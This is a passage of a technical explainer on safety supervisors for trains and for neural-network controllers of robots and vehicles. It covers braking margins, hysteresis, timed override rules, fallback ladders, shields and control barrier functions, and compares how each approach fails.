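The share is smallest for the fastest train because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance covered during a fixed time grows only in proportion to speed.

A service brake step would add to these totals. ERA's formula for the driver's time implies that the slower freight train's service brake takes 19.6 s to build up, during which the train covers about 545 m at 100 km/h. By the gap rule, a service brake step would need roughly that much extra distance, a quarter of the present total, to reliably spare this train an emergency stop. Trains whose service brakes build up slowly would need the most extra distance and would also take the longest to benefit from the step.

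On a busy line, this distance limits how many trains can run. At 300 km/h, a train covers 7,513 m in 90 s. If we assume that the lengths of the signalling section and the train, plus system delays, add another 30 s, trains can follow one another every 120 s, or 30 an hour. Without the driver's 13 s, the interval would fall to 107 s, and the line could carry almost 34. These are theoretical maximums, but each second of warning adds a full second to the interval between trains.

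Smaller margins do not always restore that capacity, because drivers react to them. Many modern trainsets use magnetic track brakes in an emergency, so their emergency braking curves are very steep. ETCS derives the permitted speed from those curves, and Vogel reports that drivers of such trains can barely follow it even with full service braking. Many drivers therefore brake before the first indication and earlier than the timetable assumes, which makes services slower and less predictable.

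The engineers in Stuttgart responded by giving up some theoretical performance. They left the intervention limits unchanged and added a gentler braking curve for the driver to follow, with a steady deceleration of about 0.75 m/s² on most regional trains. Early feedback from over 25,000 km of test runs is that the curves on two of the train types are "sporty" but drivable. Vogel expects only a small loss of capacity, partly because the signalling sections there are short, but the railway has not yet been able to quantify the loss.

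The project found savings in the general brake model, which assumes a build-up time of at least 5.77 s for these trains, although their brakes take only 1 to 2 s. With their own brake data loaded, the trains can start braking about 4 s later at every speed reduction, with no loss of real safety margin.

Automatic train operation could also recover some of the driver's time. According to Vogel, the software may run up to the brake intervention limits under ETCS, and the earlier limits no longer matter. It still needs some reaction time and spare braking effort, so it would recover less than 13 s.

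### Braking a train that is already braking

Some of the ETCS margin provides no protection. *ETCS Braking curves* (Marek, 2024), from the Czech signalling company AŽD, reports that the system can intervene on a train that is braking gently but would stop well before its target, because the calculation assumes a constant (or increasing) train speed and a constant brake build-up time.

The speed assumption does the most harm near the end of a stop. In a hypothetical example that ignores measurement errors, a freight train's emergency brake takes 15 s to build up and then decelerates the train at 0.6 m/s². The driver is braking steadily at 0.3 m/s² and will stop 20 m before the target. At each moment, the calculation assumes the train will hold its current speed for 15 s before the emergency brake takes effect.

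| Speed | Distance left | Distance the train will actually use | Distance calculated for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 1,062 m | 1,042 m | 896 m |
| 72 km/h | 687 m | 667 m | 633 m |
| 54 km/h | 395 m | 375 m | 413 m |

Somewhere between 72 and 54 km/h, the calculated stopping distance exceeds the distance left, and ETCS commands the emergency brake on a train that would have stopped in time.

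AŽD proposes using the measured deceleration instead. If a train is braking hard enough to stop before its target, its supervision limits are removed for as long as it keeps braking that hard. However, the driver may release the brake. In the example, releasing it at 54 km/h would leave ETCS 395 m to make a stop that may need 413 m. The present rule is wasteful because it guards against this. Any replacement must either rely only on braking that will continue or count the braking force already applied towards the emergency stop.

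AŽD also argues that the excess margin can reduce safety. Where trains must stop close to the end of their permitted track, for instance at a platform, railways avoid the early interventions by allowing a release speed or letting the driver override the limit. Both weaken the supervision and leave more to the driver. AŽD has a commercial interest in the change, and its argument is based on calculations and simulations, but the mechanism follows from the formula.

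The newest generation of the specification, Baseline 4, which entered EU law in 2023, corrects the second assumption. The old calculation used one build-up time for every target, as if the brake did nothing for that time and then acted at full force. This overstates the distance for small speed reductions, because a brake that is still building up already slows the train. Suppose that brake force rises steadily over 20 s to give 0.5 m/s². The train then loses 1 m/s in 8.9 s. The old calculation gives 12 s, made up of 10 s of no braking and 2 s of full braking, so at 100 km/h the braking starts about 85 m too early. The new method calculates a separate build-up time for each target from the speed the train has to lose. Marek says its developers validated it against more than 4,000 measurements, and that Dutch drivers tried it in a simulator.

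The constant-speed assumption was still in place in September 2024, when Marek gave 2027, with a question mark, as the date for a possible solution. The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 lists new tests, reduced versions of the specification and transition rules as its main reasons, but not this assumption. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024), in *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour*, list other open questions, including how to avoid assuming the worst gradient under the train and how to handle poor grip better.

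Nuisance interventions can also occur when a train's own control system and its ETCS computer measure speed differently. A train that cruise control holds exactly at the limit by one measurement can then be over it by the other. *Pre-asessment bundles and Change Requests* (Domínguez Fernández and Bitsch, 2025) proposes sending the ETCS measurement to the train's control system to prevent such interventions. Unlike a wider margin, this requires no extra distance.

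### Margins around a learned controller

ETCS needs no model of the driver because it can assume the worst case for the train's next few seconds. A supervisor can likewise assume that a neural network will issue the worst possible command, if that command is not too dangerous. Otherwise, the supervisor needs a model of what the network might do.

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) begins each control cycle with a range that must contain the true state. It uses the known limits on sensor noise to calculate which readings the network might receive, and then the lowest and highest commands the network could produce from those readings. It adds the largest possible outside disturbance to get the range for the next cycle. If the whole range lies inside the safe region, the system is safe. If part of it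 lies outside, the monitor cannot distinguish an unsafe system from a range that is too wide.

The width of the range therefore sets the margin. Suppose a learned cruise control must stay at least 25 m behind the car in front and the range is 6 m wide. The monitor can confirm safety only while the middle of the range is at 28 m or more. Halving the width moves this point to 26.5 m. Lan and colleagues narrow the range by analyzing the network's neurons together rather than separately, since many combinations of extreme values cannot occur. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control. The method's guarantee holds only if the noise and disturbances stay within the limits the engineers assumed.

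The margin needs a separate allowance for computing delay, based on the longest delay rather than the average. A drone flying at 10 m/s travels 0.3 m in the 30 ms its network usually takes to compute an output. If the slowest output takes 150 ms, the margin has to cover 1.5 m, plus another 0.5 m if the monitor checks only every 50 ms.

When nobody can give firm limits, engineers can set the margin from recorded errors, for example by conformal prediction. Suppose a monitor predicts how close a robot will come to an obstacle. The engineers make 99 test runs and, for each one, record the largest amount by which the monitor overestimated the distance. They rank the 99 errors from smallest to largest and use the 95th as the margin. If the next run is drawn from the same conditions, the chance that its error exceeds the margin is at most 5%.

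Reaching a probability of one in a billion from recorded errors would take about a billion test runs. ETCS reaches it by modelling the parts of a brake, whose failures engineers understand individually. A neural network has no comparable list of parts, so margins based on recorded errors usually carry much weaker guarantees. Retraining the controller or moving it to a new site can also break the assumption that conditions are the same.

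The guarantee on false alarms must also cover the whole run, not just a single check. A monitor that makes 20 checks a second with a 1% false alarm rate per check will raise a false alarm about every five seconds. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 1% over a ten-minute run of 12,000 checks, it is enough to keep the rate per check at or below 0.01/12,000, or one in 1.2 million.

### Missed against nuisance interventions

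If the monitor produces a probability of harm, the costs of the two errors give the threshold. Let *H* be the harm that a needed intervention prevents and *N* the cost of a needless one. Intervening is worthwhile when the probability *p* satisfies

*p* > *N* / (*N* + *H*)

The threshold is 1% if a missed intervention is 99 times as bad as a needless one, and 20% if it is only four times as bad. A mild step has a smaller *N* than a hard stop, so it can begin at a lower probability, provided that it still prevents much of the harm. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten situations rated at 10% goes wrong.

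The two software-agent thresholds described earlier, from *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), illustrate the trade-off. For every 100 failures, the looser threshold caught about 85, which was 74 more than the strict one, but raised about 14 false alarms. That is about five extra catches for each false alarm, so loosening the threshold is worthwhile unless a false alarm does more than five times as much harm as catching a failure prevents.

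That ratio depends on how often the agents fail. If failures become ten times rarer while the number of healthy runs stays the same, the looser threshold still raises about 14 false alarms but catches only eight or nine failures, so more than 60% of its alarms are false. It now catches only one additional failure for every two false alarms. A threshold chosen on a test set full of failures will therefore look much worse on a controller that rarely fails, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

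### Stopping the supervisor from flickering

Even a well-chosen threshold can make an intervention switch on and off rapidly if the system stays close to it. Suppose a monitor takes ten speed readings a second, each up to 1 km/h too high or too low, and brakes whenever a reading exceeds 100 km/h. At a true speed of 100 km/h, the brake command may switch on and off several times a second.

Hysteresis keeps noise from repeatedly switching an intervention on and off by using one threshold to start it and a lower one to end it. The gap between the thresholds must be wider than the full spread of the noise, here 2 km/h. The release rule for the ETCS service brake is an example of hysteresis.

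Hysteresis makes a repeated error recur less often but does not end it. Suppose a faulty controller accelerates the train at 0.5 m/s² every time it regains control, and the brake slows the train at 1 m/s². At a limit of 160 km/h, ETCS uses a gap of 7.75 km/h, so the speed takes 2.2 s to fall through the gap and 4.3 s to climb back. The cycle repeats every 6.5 s until something else breaks it, such as a latch that holds until a person resets it.

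Hysteresis does not prevent switching when a false reading jumps across both thresholds. A minimum dwell time limits such switching by keeping the supervisor in its new state for a set period, such as 5 s, regardless of the readings. It also gives a backup controller time to settle the system. Rapid switching can make a system unstable even if either controller alone would keep it stable.

A dwell time makes every nuisance intervention last at least that long. With a dwell time of 5 s, braking at 1 m/s² takes 18 km/h off the speed even if the alarm was false and cleared at once. The dwell time should apply only to the return towards normal operation. If a supervisor had to stay in its milder step for 5 s before it could escalate, the severe step would be delayed by those 5 s and would need a larger margin to cover them.

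## How does a supervisor choose between slowing, switching and stopping?

Margins determine when an intervention begins, but a supervisor with several responses also needs a rule for choosing one. ETCS compares the train's speed and position with a graded series of limits, and some supervisors for learned controllers work similarly. Others use timers, try fallbacks in a fixed order, search for a replacement command or calculate the risk of each option.

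### Thresholds on one danger variable

In *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning*, Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026) tested a supervisor with four modes on a 6,000 kg autonomous robot driving over asphalt and loose soil. A learned planner chose how the robot accelerated and turned. They trained the planner in simulation by reinforcement learning and froze it before putting it on the robot. Cameras supplied the robot's position 20 times a second.

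The supervisor confines each trip to a circle centred halfway between the start and the goal. The radius *O* is half the distance between them plus a fixed offset. If *E* is the robot's measured distance from the centre, the danger variable is

ρ = *E* / *O*

which is 0 at the centre of the circle and 1 at its edge.

| Mode | Condition for entering it | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Run | ρ < 0.85 and the position signal looks normal | Lets the planner drive |
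| Warning | ρ ≥ 0.85 | Scales down the commanded speed |
| Brake | *E* ≥ *O* − 0.10 m, or the position signal looks faulty | Brings the robot to a halt at 0.10 m/s² |
| Safe-return | The robot has braked | Sends the robot to a fixed inspection site |

Warning mode restricts the controller and, despite its name, does not alert anyone. Dividing by *O* allows the same threshold to be used for trips of any length, but the offset has to be set according to the trip's length. The robot is closest to the edge of the circle at the start and the goal. Each leg of the asphalt course was 6.7 m long, so the robot would begin and end every leg in Warning mode unless the offset exceeded 0.59 m, and a leg twice as long would need twice the offset.

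The last 0.10 m before the edge is a guard band, which allows for the time between checks. The supervisor checks the position every 0.05 s. If the measured position changes by at most *u* metres per second, *E* can grow by at most 0.05*u* between two checks. A robot that is still short of the guard band at one check therefore cannot reach the edge before the next, provided that

0.10 > 0.05 × *u*

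This holds for any speed below 2 m/s, and the planner's top speed is only 0.25 m/s.

The argument covers the delay in noticing the danger but not the distance needed to stop. Braking at 0.10 m/s² from the full speed of 0.25 m/s takes 31 cm, so a robot that entered the guard band at that speed, heading straight outwards, would stop about 20 cm beyond the edge. To stop inside the circle, it must enter the guard band at no more than about 0.14 m/s, so warning mode must already have slowed it to roughly half speed. The hard response therefore depends on the mild one, unlike in ETCS, where the emergency brake limit protects the train even if every earlier step fails.

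The guarantee also applies only to the measured position. In an earlier assessment on the same robot, the camera-based position typically differed from a combined satellite and inertial reference by about half a metre, which is five times the width of the guard band.

The supervisor treats the position signal as faulty if the position jumps by more than 10 cm, the heading jumps by more than 0.1 radians (about 6°), or the signal disappears for more than half a second. At top speed the robot moves 1.25 cm between checks, so a 10 cm jump cannot be real movement. The ceiling speed monitor in ETCS has no such test and treats a jump in the speed reading as real. Both supervisors brake, but the robot's supervisor has identified a sensor fault and can respond to it differently afterwards.

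The supervisor latches, so after braking the robot abandons its task, returns to the inspection site and does not resume the original trip by itself. Heydari Shahna and colleagues injected one position fault on asphalt and one on loose soil. Both times the supervisor stopped the robot and brought it back to a measured position within 1 cm of the site. They reported no separate result for Warning mode, and they caution that two runs in an area without obstacles do not guarantee safety in general. The return trip relied on the cameras whose signal had just failed. That works after a brief fault, but after a lasting one the robot would be driving back with a wrong position estimate, and staying where it stopped could be safer.

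### Rules with timers

A supervisor can't tell from speed alone whether a car is stuck or has paused to change direction, but it can with a timer, because the pause soon ends. *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor built around such timers for a neural network that parks a simulated car. The network receives camera images, the car's motion and the position of the target space, and outputs throttle, brake, steering and gear.

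Without a supervisor, the network parked correctly in 327 of 384 attempts. In the failures, it drove out of the car park, braked too late near obstacles, or kept switching between throttle and brake after stopping. The researchers wrote a rule for each type of failure, and the supervisor applies the rules ten times a second.

| State | Condition | Override | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No other rule applies | None | No timer |
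| Speed limit | The car reaches 7.5 km/h | Throttle off | No timer |
| Stall | The car stays below 2 km/h with the brake off and almost no throttle for 2.1 s | 30% throttle | 1 s |
| Target stop | The car is within 7.5 cm of the target along one axis of the map | Throttle off, 90% brake, wheels straight | 2.1 s |
| Boundary | The car drives forwards past a set line near the edge of the car park | Throttle off, 30% brake | 0.4 s |
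| Forced recovery | The boundary state has ended | Reverse at 30% throttle with full steering | 2.5 s |

Some of these overrides slow the car, but the stall rule adds throttle, because a car that stops halfway into a parking space has also failed. The same rule would create a hazard where standing still was safe and moving might not be.

The boundary and recovery states work because they change the network's input. Near the edge of the car park, the network's internal map of the surroundings lost the target space, or placed it between the last space and the pavement. The car then stopped in the wrong place or drove out onto the road. As the supervisor reversed the car, the target reappeared on the map, and the network finished parking by itself. A brief takeover was enough because the fault depended on where the car was. If the network had been faulty everywhere, it would have driven back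 to the boundary and repeated the cycle.

With the supervisor, successes rose to 375 of 384 attempts, while collisions fell from 11 to 4 and timeouts from 29 to 3. Some of the gain may come from how the test defines success. An attempt counts as a success only if the throttle stays at zero for 2 seconds, and the target stop rule holds the brake for 2.1 seconds. A car that was already in its space but still twitching between throttle and brake therefore changed from a timeout to a success. That twitching could be dangerous in a real car, but stopping it matters less than preventing a collision.

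The researchers also removed three rules one at a time. Successes fell by 16 without the target stop, by 22 without the speed limit and by 30 without the boundary rule. These losses total 68, but the whole supervisor had added only 48 successes, which suggests that some attempts needed more than one rule. Raising the speed limit to 12.5 km/h cut the average parking time from 21.3 s to 18.4 s but lowered the success rate from 97.7% to 94.0%. Lowering the limit to 5 km/h produced no additional successes and increased the average parking time to 25.5 s.

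Gao and colleagues state that their supervisor has no formal safety guarantee, and that even its normal state does not mean the car is safe. They chose the rules after inspecting failures in the same car park where they later tested them. The boundary is a fixed coordinate on that map, and the simulator gives the supervisor the car's exact position, which a real car would have to estimate. Two kinds of failure remained. If the car badly overshot its space, no rule made it stop, and it parked in the wrong space. On some clear paths, conflicting commands from the network and the supervisor made the car alternate between throttle and brake until time ran out.

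### Stopping first and grading afterwards

ETCS applies its mild responses before the hard one, which uses up track distance. A robot that can safely stand still can instead stop first and begin graded responses afterwards, as does the supervisor described in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026).

In normal operation, a vision-language-action model and other planners propose up to 16 short sequences of movements. A second learned model predicts how far each would advance the task and how likely it is to cause a collision. A shield with no learned parts then removes every sequence that fails any of eight checks, including those for obstacles, joint limits, balance and forbidden areas. The robot starts the best-ranked sequence that remains. One check requires that the robot can still carry out a verified stop at the end of the part of the sequence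 it is about to execute. The robot therefore stays within the recoverable set, as long as the model of its body and the map of its surroundings are accurate.

If no sequence passes, the supervisor works down a ladder:

1. It stops the robot with the verified braking manoeuvre.
2. It reverses the robot a short way to the last state in which some action was allowed.
3. It asks the planners for more and shorter proposals, with more variety.
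4. It calls a person to take over by remote control, and saves the recording for later analysis.

The supervisor tries these in order until one succeeds. Success has to mean that the robot can continue its task. Otherwise, since the stop is always available, the supervisor would never go past the first step.

Stopping first removes the need for a gap between thresholds, because the supervisor can spend several seconds on a new plan while the robot is stationary without using up any safety margin. The later steps are graded by how much effort and help they require, since the stop has already dealt with the immediate danger. Reversing is still somewhat risky, because a person may have stepped behind the robot since it passed. The order also assumes that stopping is safe, which is usually true for a robot arm at a table but not for a car in a motorway lane.

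Zhong and colleagues want researchers to report how often a robot falls back on the ladder as well as how often it collides, because a robot that never moved would have no collisions. Their simulation of ten manipulation tasks, with 600 runs per configuration, shows a milder form of the same problem.

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's first proposal, no shield | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
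| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Shield and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Shield and random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

The shield alone prevented most collisions but left more robots stuck, and the success rate barely changed. It could reject bad movements but had no way of identifying which of the rest would advance the task. Adding the learned ranking raised the success rate by 7 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* ≈ 0.014). The combination succeeded 3 percentage points more often than ranking alone, which could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.29), but its collision rate was only a third of that for ranking alone.

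The fallback column combines all four steps, so it cannot show whether the 8% were mostly brief stops or calls for human help. That difference would matter a great deal to a company with one operator for fifty robots. Zhong and colleagues work for a robotics company and have not tested the system on a physical robot.

They measured computing times on the robot's own computer. The shield takes 14 ms, while the full decision, including the learned predictions, typically takes 590 ms. The shield therefore never waits for the ranking. If the ranking is late, the robot continues with the planners and the shield, and only the quality of its choices suffers.

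### Replacing an unsafe command

A supervisor can also replace a single command with a safe one and leave the controller in charge. Early learned train controllers rarely had this protection. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023) lists eleven earlier studies that used reinforcement learning to drive trains. Four relied on a penalty for speeding, which discourages speeding but cannot prevent it. Zhao adds that designers can only find out whether a penalty is large enough by running simulations.

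Zhao's controller sets the traction or braking effort of an urban train. Its training reward was based on energy use, punctuality and comfort. A post-shield checks each command against a formal specification. In a simple example with a limit of 120 km/h, the specification keeps the speed between 1 and 119 km/h and requires the train to coast between accelerating and braking. The coasting rule makes the ride smoother but would delay braking in an emergency, so a real supervisor would need to rank its rules.

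When the shield rejects a command, several safe replacements may remain. A search simulates each one, takes the network's own suggestions for the steps that follow and discards any that are unsafe. During training, it looks ahead to the next update of the network, at most five steps away. It scores each option as

value = immediate reward + 0.9 × average value of the next steps

and picks the highest. The search therefore looks for the replacement that does least harm to the timetable, energy use and comfort. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) offers another option, the nearest safe command, as in a safety filter. That needs no search, but it can be short-sighted. If a lower speed limit lies just ahead, coasting may be better than slightly reduced power, even though reduced power is closer to what the controller proposed.

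In simulations of 16 track sections on a metro line in Chengdu, the train never exceeded the speed limit. Zhao also reduced interventions by training a second network on the best complete runs, including the corrected commands. With one learning algorithm, the shield alone intervened between 18 and 104 times per run, depending on the section, but adding the search and the second network cut this to less than once per run on average. With another algorithm, the count fell from 19–136 to 0–27, though it hardly changed in one section. These reductions matter because a network may never learn to avoid errors that the shield always corrects.

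Trains with a clean safety record could still run far behind schedule. The first algorithm's trains took 136 s on average to cover one section with a planned time of 86 s. When Zhao used a trained network on a section it had not been trained on, the train kept to the speed limit but took 1,147 s instead of the planned 276 s.

Zhao recognised that a shield can also hide a useless controller. A network that always commands full power might still complete the journey, because the shield would slow the train whenever it went too fast. Completed journeys and speeding alone would not distinguish this network from a better one, so Zhao tested it and counted the shield's interventions. In one section, the shield intervened 102 times with constant full power and 48 times with the transferred network. The transferred network had learned something useful, but it still depended heavily on the shield.

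The search usually finished within 20 ms, well under a typical control cycle of 200 ms. A real train would need a limit on the longest search time, a simple default command for when the search ran out of time, and a prediction that allowed for wet rails and weak brakes. Zhao tested the method only in simulation, where the train responds to commands as its equations predict.

### Choosing by calculated risk

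Engineers can use controller synthesis instead of writing each threshold by hand. They describe the situations, the possible responses and the drawbacks of each response, and software computes the best response to each situation. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) applies this method to robots that work alongside people.

Graded responses can emerge from such a calculation. Suppose a worker has probability *p* of reaching into a robot arm's path in the next few seconds. Contact at full speed is a loss of 1,000 units, and contact at low speed is a loss of 100. Slowing down loses 1 unit of work. Stopping is a loss of 5 units and prevents any harm.

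| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000*p* | *p* is below 0.11% |
| Slow down | 1 + 100*p* | *p* is between 0.11% and 4% |
| Stop | 5 | *p* is above 4% |

Suppose contact at low speed is almost as harmful, with a loss of 900. Slowing down then never has the lowest expected loss, so the best rule has one threshold, at 0.5%, above which the robot stops.

Real synthesis also has to account for what happens next, since slowing down now may make a later stop possible. This requires a model of how each situation leads to others. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a software agent crosses a slippery grid next to lava. The shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever falling in, and limits the agent's actions using a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1%. In a second test, an opponent tries to catch the agent. The shield uses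 a worst-case model of the opponent and a threshold of zero, and the agent quickly learns to reach its goal without being caught.

A grid is small enough for such a calculation, but a robot described by ten quantities with ten values each has ten billion possible states, so engineers have to simplify. Any hazard they leave out has no effect on the result. How bad each outcome is relative to the others is also a matter of judgement. In the first example above, the robot slows down at a risk of 0.11% only because someone decided that contact at full speed is a thousand times as bad as a brief slowdown.

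Many industrial designs use fixed speed limits instead of these probabilities. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), presented at a workshop at MIT, describes such a design from Amazon Robotics. The robots carry warehouse stock among human workers at up to 2 m/s, and a neural network combines data from their laser scanners and cameras. The design starts from a hypothetical robot that can only run normally or make an emergency stop. An analysis of how that robot's commands could become unsafe led to a supervisor that can also change the operating mode or reduce speed.

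| Situation | Required response |
|---|---|
| A person is within 2 m | At most 1 m/s |
| A person is within 1 m | At most 0.5 m/s |
| A person is within braking distance | Stop command within 100 ms in 95% of cases, and never later than 150 ms |
| Inputs look unfamiliar or a sensor is deteriorating | Reduction to at most 0.5 m/s within 2 s |

The robot has to start slowing before it reaches a distance limit. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², going from 2 m/s to 1 m/s takes 1.5 m, so to meet a limit set 2 m from a stationary person, it must start slowing 3.5 m away. If someone steps out from behind a shelf closer than that, the robot cannot slow down in time, so the supervisor must be able to go straight to a stop.

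The distance limits also depend on the network recognising the person. Negri's examples of possible failures include staff in yellow vests, whom the network might not recognise because its training data did not match. The last rule in the table is meant to catch such cases, since it responds to doubt about the network's perception and does not depend on anyone's location. But a robot at 2 m/s can travel up to 4 m in the two seconds allowed, so it could hit an unrecognised person 3 m away before it slows down.

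The analysis also includes errors that only a graded supervisor can make, such as slowing the robot to 1.5 m/s when 1 m/s is needed. Both kinds of supervisor can let the robot start again too early, for example when the network's confidence rises again while a person is still 0.8 m away. The release condition should therefore include the distance to the person as well as the network's confidence.

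Commands can also get lost. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency stop command and the robot carries on. The supervisor would therefore expect a confirmation within 10 ms and, if none arrives, repeat the command up to three times. Negri listed the 30-day trial with ten robots and the six-month trial with 120 robots as still to be scheduled. The design has targets but no field results yet, so it is not known whether the extra speed levels reduce injuries or delays.

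### What each rule requires and how it fails

| Rule | Information it requires | Typical failure | When the learned controller takes over again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (Heydari Shahna and colleagues) | One measured variable and how fast it can change | A measurement error larger than the margin hides the danger | Not automatically |
| Timers (Gao and colleagues) | The controller's usual failures and how long each takes to correct | A new kind of failure triggers no rule | When the timer ends |
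| Stop, then fallbacks (Zhong and colleagues) | A map of obstacles and a verified way to stop | An obstacle is missing from the map, or the robot stops too often to be useful | When an allowed action exists |
| Substitution (Zhao) | A prediction of what each command will do | The prediction is wrong, or the shield hides a poor controller | At the next command |
| Calculated risk | Probabilities and costs for every situation in the model | A wrong probability or cost leads to the wrong response | When the calculation favours it |

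The differences matter most when a sensor fails. Suppose the estimated position suddenly shifts by 2 m although the vehicle has barely moved. The four-mode robot supervisor would detect an impossible jump, brake and abandon the task. The parking supervisor has no check on its position, so it could apply the brake in the wrong place or let the car cross the boundary. The warehouse design calls for a position reset or a lower speed once the error exceeds 0.2 m. This disrupts the task less than a stop if the estimate soon recovers, but until then the robot keeps moving with a position estimate that has already exceeded the error limit.

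## Can the limit tighten continuously instead of in steps?

Most of the supervisors described so far change their response at thresholds. ETCS, for example, commands full service braking once a train exceeds the service brake threshold, although the brakes are off just below it. A continuous supervisor avoids this jump. It doesn't change the learned controller's commands when the system is far from danger, and its corrections grow until it has full control at the edge of the recoverable set.

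The limit can tighten continuously in two main ways. An optimising filter, the safety filter from the first section, applies the safe command closest to the learned controller's. A blend averages the learned controller's command with the backup's and gives the backup more weight as the danger grows.

### The control barrier condition

Both methods need a number, *h*, that measures how far the system is from the edge of the recoverable set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. For the vehicle in the first section, which can brake at 5 m/s², a natural choice is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

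*h* = *d* − *v*²/10

At 20 m/s and 100 m from the obstacle, the vehicle's spare distance *h* is 100 − 40 = 60 m. This example leaves out delays and measurement errors, which a real design would also subtract.

The control barrier condition limits how fast the spare distance may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, which depends on the command. On the right, engineers choose the constant *γ*, which sets the share of the spare distance that the vehicle may use up per second. With *γ* = 0.5 and 60 m to spare, *h* may shrink at up to 30 m/s. With 2 m to spare, it may shrink at only 1 m/s, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. More general versions replace *γh* with any function that is zero at the edge and rises with *h*.

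To turn this into a limit on the command, let *u* be the commanded acceleration, with braking negative. The distance shrinks at *v* metres per second, and the braking distance changes at *vu*/5, so

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/5

Substituting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ 5(*γh*/*v* − 1)

The filter applies the learned controller's command or this limit, whichever is lower. The table shows the limit at 20 m/s for a vehicle that can accelerate at up to 3 m/s².

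| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance | Highest command, *γ* = 0.5 | Highest command, *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | No limit | No limit |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² | No limit |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | No limit |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | −4.4 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

If the learned controller has not detected the obstacle and tries to hold 20 m/s, the filter with *γ* = 0.5 begins to brake 80 m away. The braking builds to 2.8 m/s² after two seconds and peaks at about 3.7 m/s². After six seconds the vehicle is less than 3 m from the obstacle and moving at under 3 m/s. It keeps slowing as it approaches and never touches the obstacle. A last-moment hard stop would begin at 40 m and brake at the full 5 m/s². With *γ* = 2, the filter starts at 50 m and eventually brakes almost as hard as the hard stop. Hobbs and colleagues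 describe the same trade-off between a gradual response that starts early and an abrupt one near the edge.

Where the filter starts to intervene depends on what the controller proposes. A controller that brakes at 3 m/s² from 80 m away would stop 13 m short of the obstacle without the filter. Its commands meet the condition throughout, so the filter never intervenes.

### When the condition cannot be met

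A barrier condition works only if the vehicle can always meet it. Here full braking keeps *h* constant, which satisfies the condition everywhere in the recoverable set. If the engineers had used the distance *d* as *h*, the condition would not limit the command, because the distance shrinks at the current speed regardless of the braking command at that instant.

The condition can also fail if *h* is based on better brakes than the vehicle has. Suppose worn brakes can deliver only 4 m/s². The gradual approach described above still succeeds, because it never needs more than 3.7 m/s². But if the obstacle first comes into view 45 m away, the condition requires 4.4 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The vehicle needs 50 m to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable when the filter finds no solution.

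Engineers can rarely write *h* as a short formula for an aircraft, but they can calculate it during flight by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state. The simulated path must stay within every limit and end in a state that the backup can hold indefinitely. The smallest margin found in these checks becomes *h*. An optimising filter must also work out how a small change in each quantity describing the current state would alter the simulated path. According to *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025), this means solving *n* + *n*² equations at every control cycle for *n* quantities. The paper's aircraft model has eight quantities and therefore needs 72 equations.

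### Blending two commands

Blending needs *h* but not those extra calculations. The applied command is

*u* = (1 − *σ*) × *u*(learned) + *σ* × *u*(backup)

where the weight *σ* rises from almost 0 far inside the recoverable set to 1 at its edge. A common choice is *σ* = e^(−*βh*), with a larger *β* making the backup come in later and more sharply.

The next table compares a blend with the filter for the same vehicle at 20 m/s. The backup always brakes at 5 m/s², *β* is 0.05 per metre and *γ* is 0.5 per second. One learned controller commands acceleration at 2 m/s² and the other commands braking at 3 m/s². Commands are in m/s².

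| Spare distance | *σ* | Controller proposes +2: blend | Filter | Controller proposes −3: blend | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.02 | +1.9 | +2 | −3.0 | −3 |
| 40 m | 0.14 | +1.1 | 0 | −3.3 | −3 |
| 20 m | 0.37 | −0.6 | −2.5 | −3.7 | −3 |
| 10 m | 0.61 | −2.2 | −3.75 | −4.2 | −3.75 |
| 0 m | 1 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With 40 m to spare, the blend lets the reckless controller keep accelerating but makes the careful one brake harder than necessary. The blend's weight depends only on the spare distance, so a good command gets the same weight as a bad one.

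The blend is nevertheless safe in theory. To leave the recoverable set, the system would have to pass through its edge. At the edge *σ* is 1, so the backup has full control, and by definition it can keep the system inside the set from there. This holds whatever the learned controller does. The actuators can also always deliver the blended command, provided they can deliver both original commands and every value between them.

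The argument requires *σ* to reach 1, giving the backup full control, at the edge of the recoverable set. If *σ* reached 1 only at the obstacle, the system would not brake fully until impact. The proof also assumes that *h* is accurate and that the command changes continuously. A computer that updates its command ten times a second therefore needs a margin for how far the system can move between updates.

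### How continuous control can behave badly

The average of two sensible commands may not be sensible. If the learned controller steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, an equal mix of the two commands sends the car straight at it. As the backup's weight grows, the car eventually turns, but later and more sharply than it would have under either controller alone.

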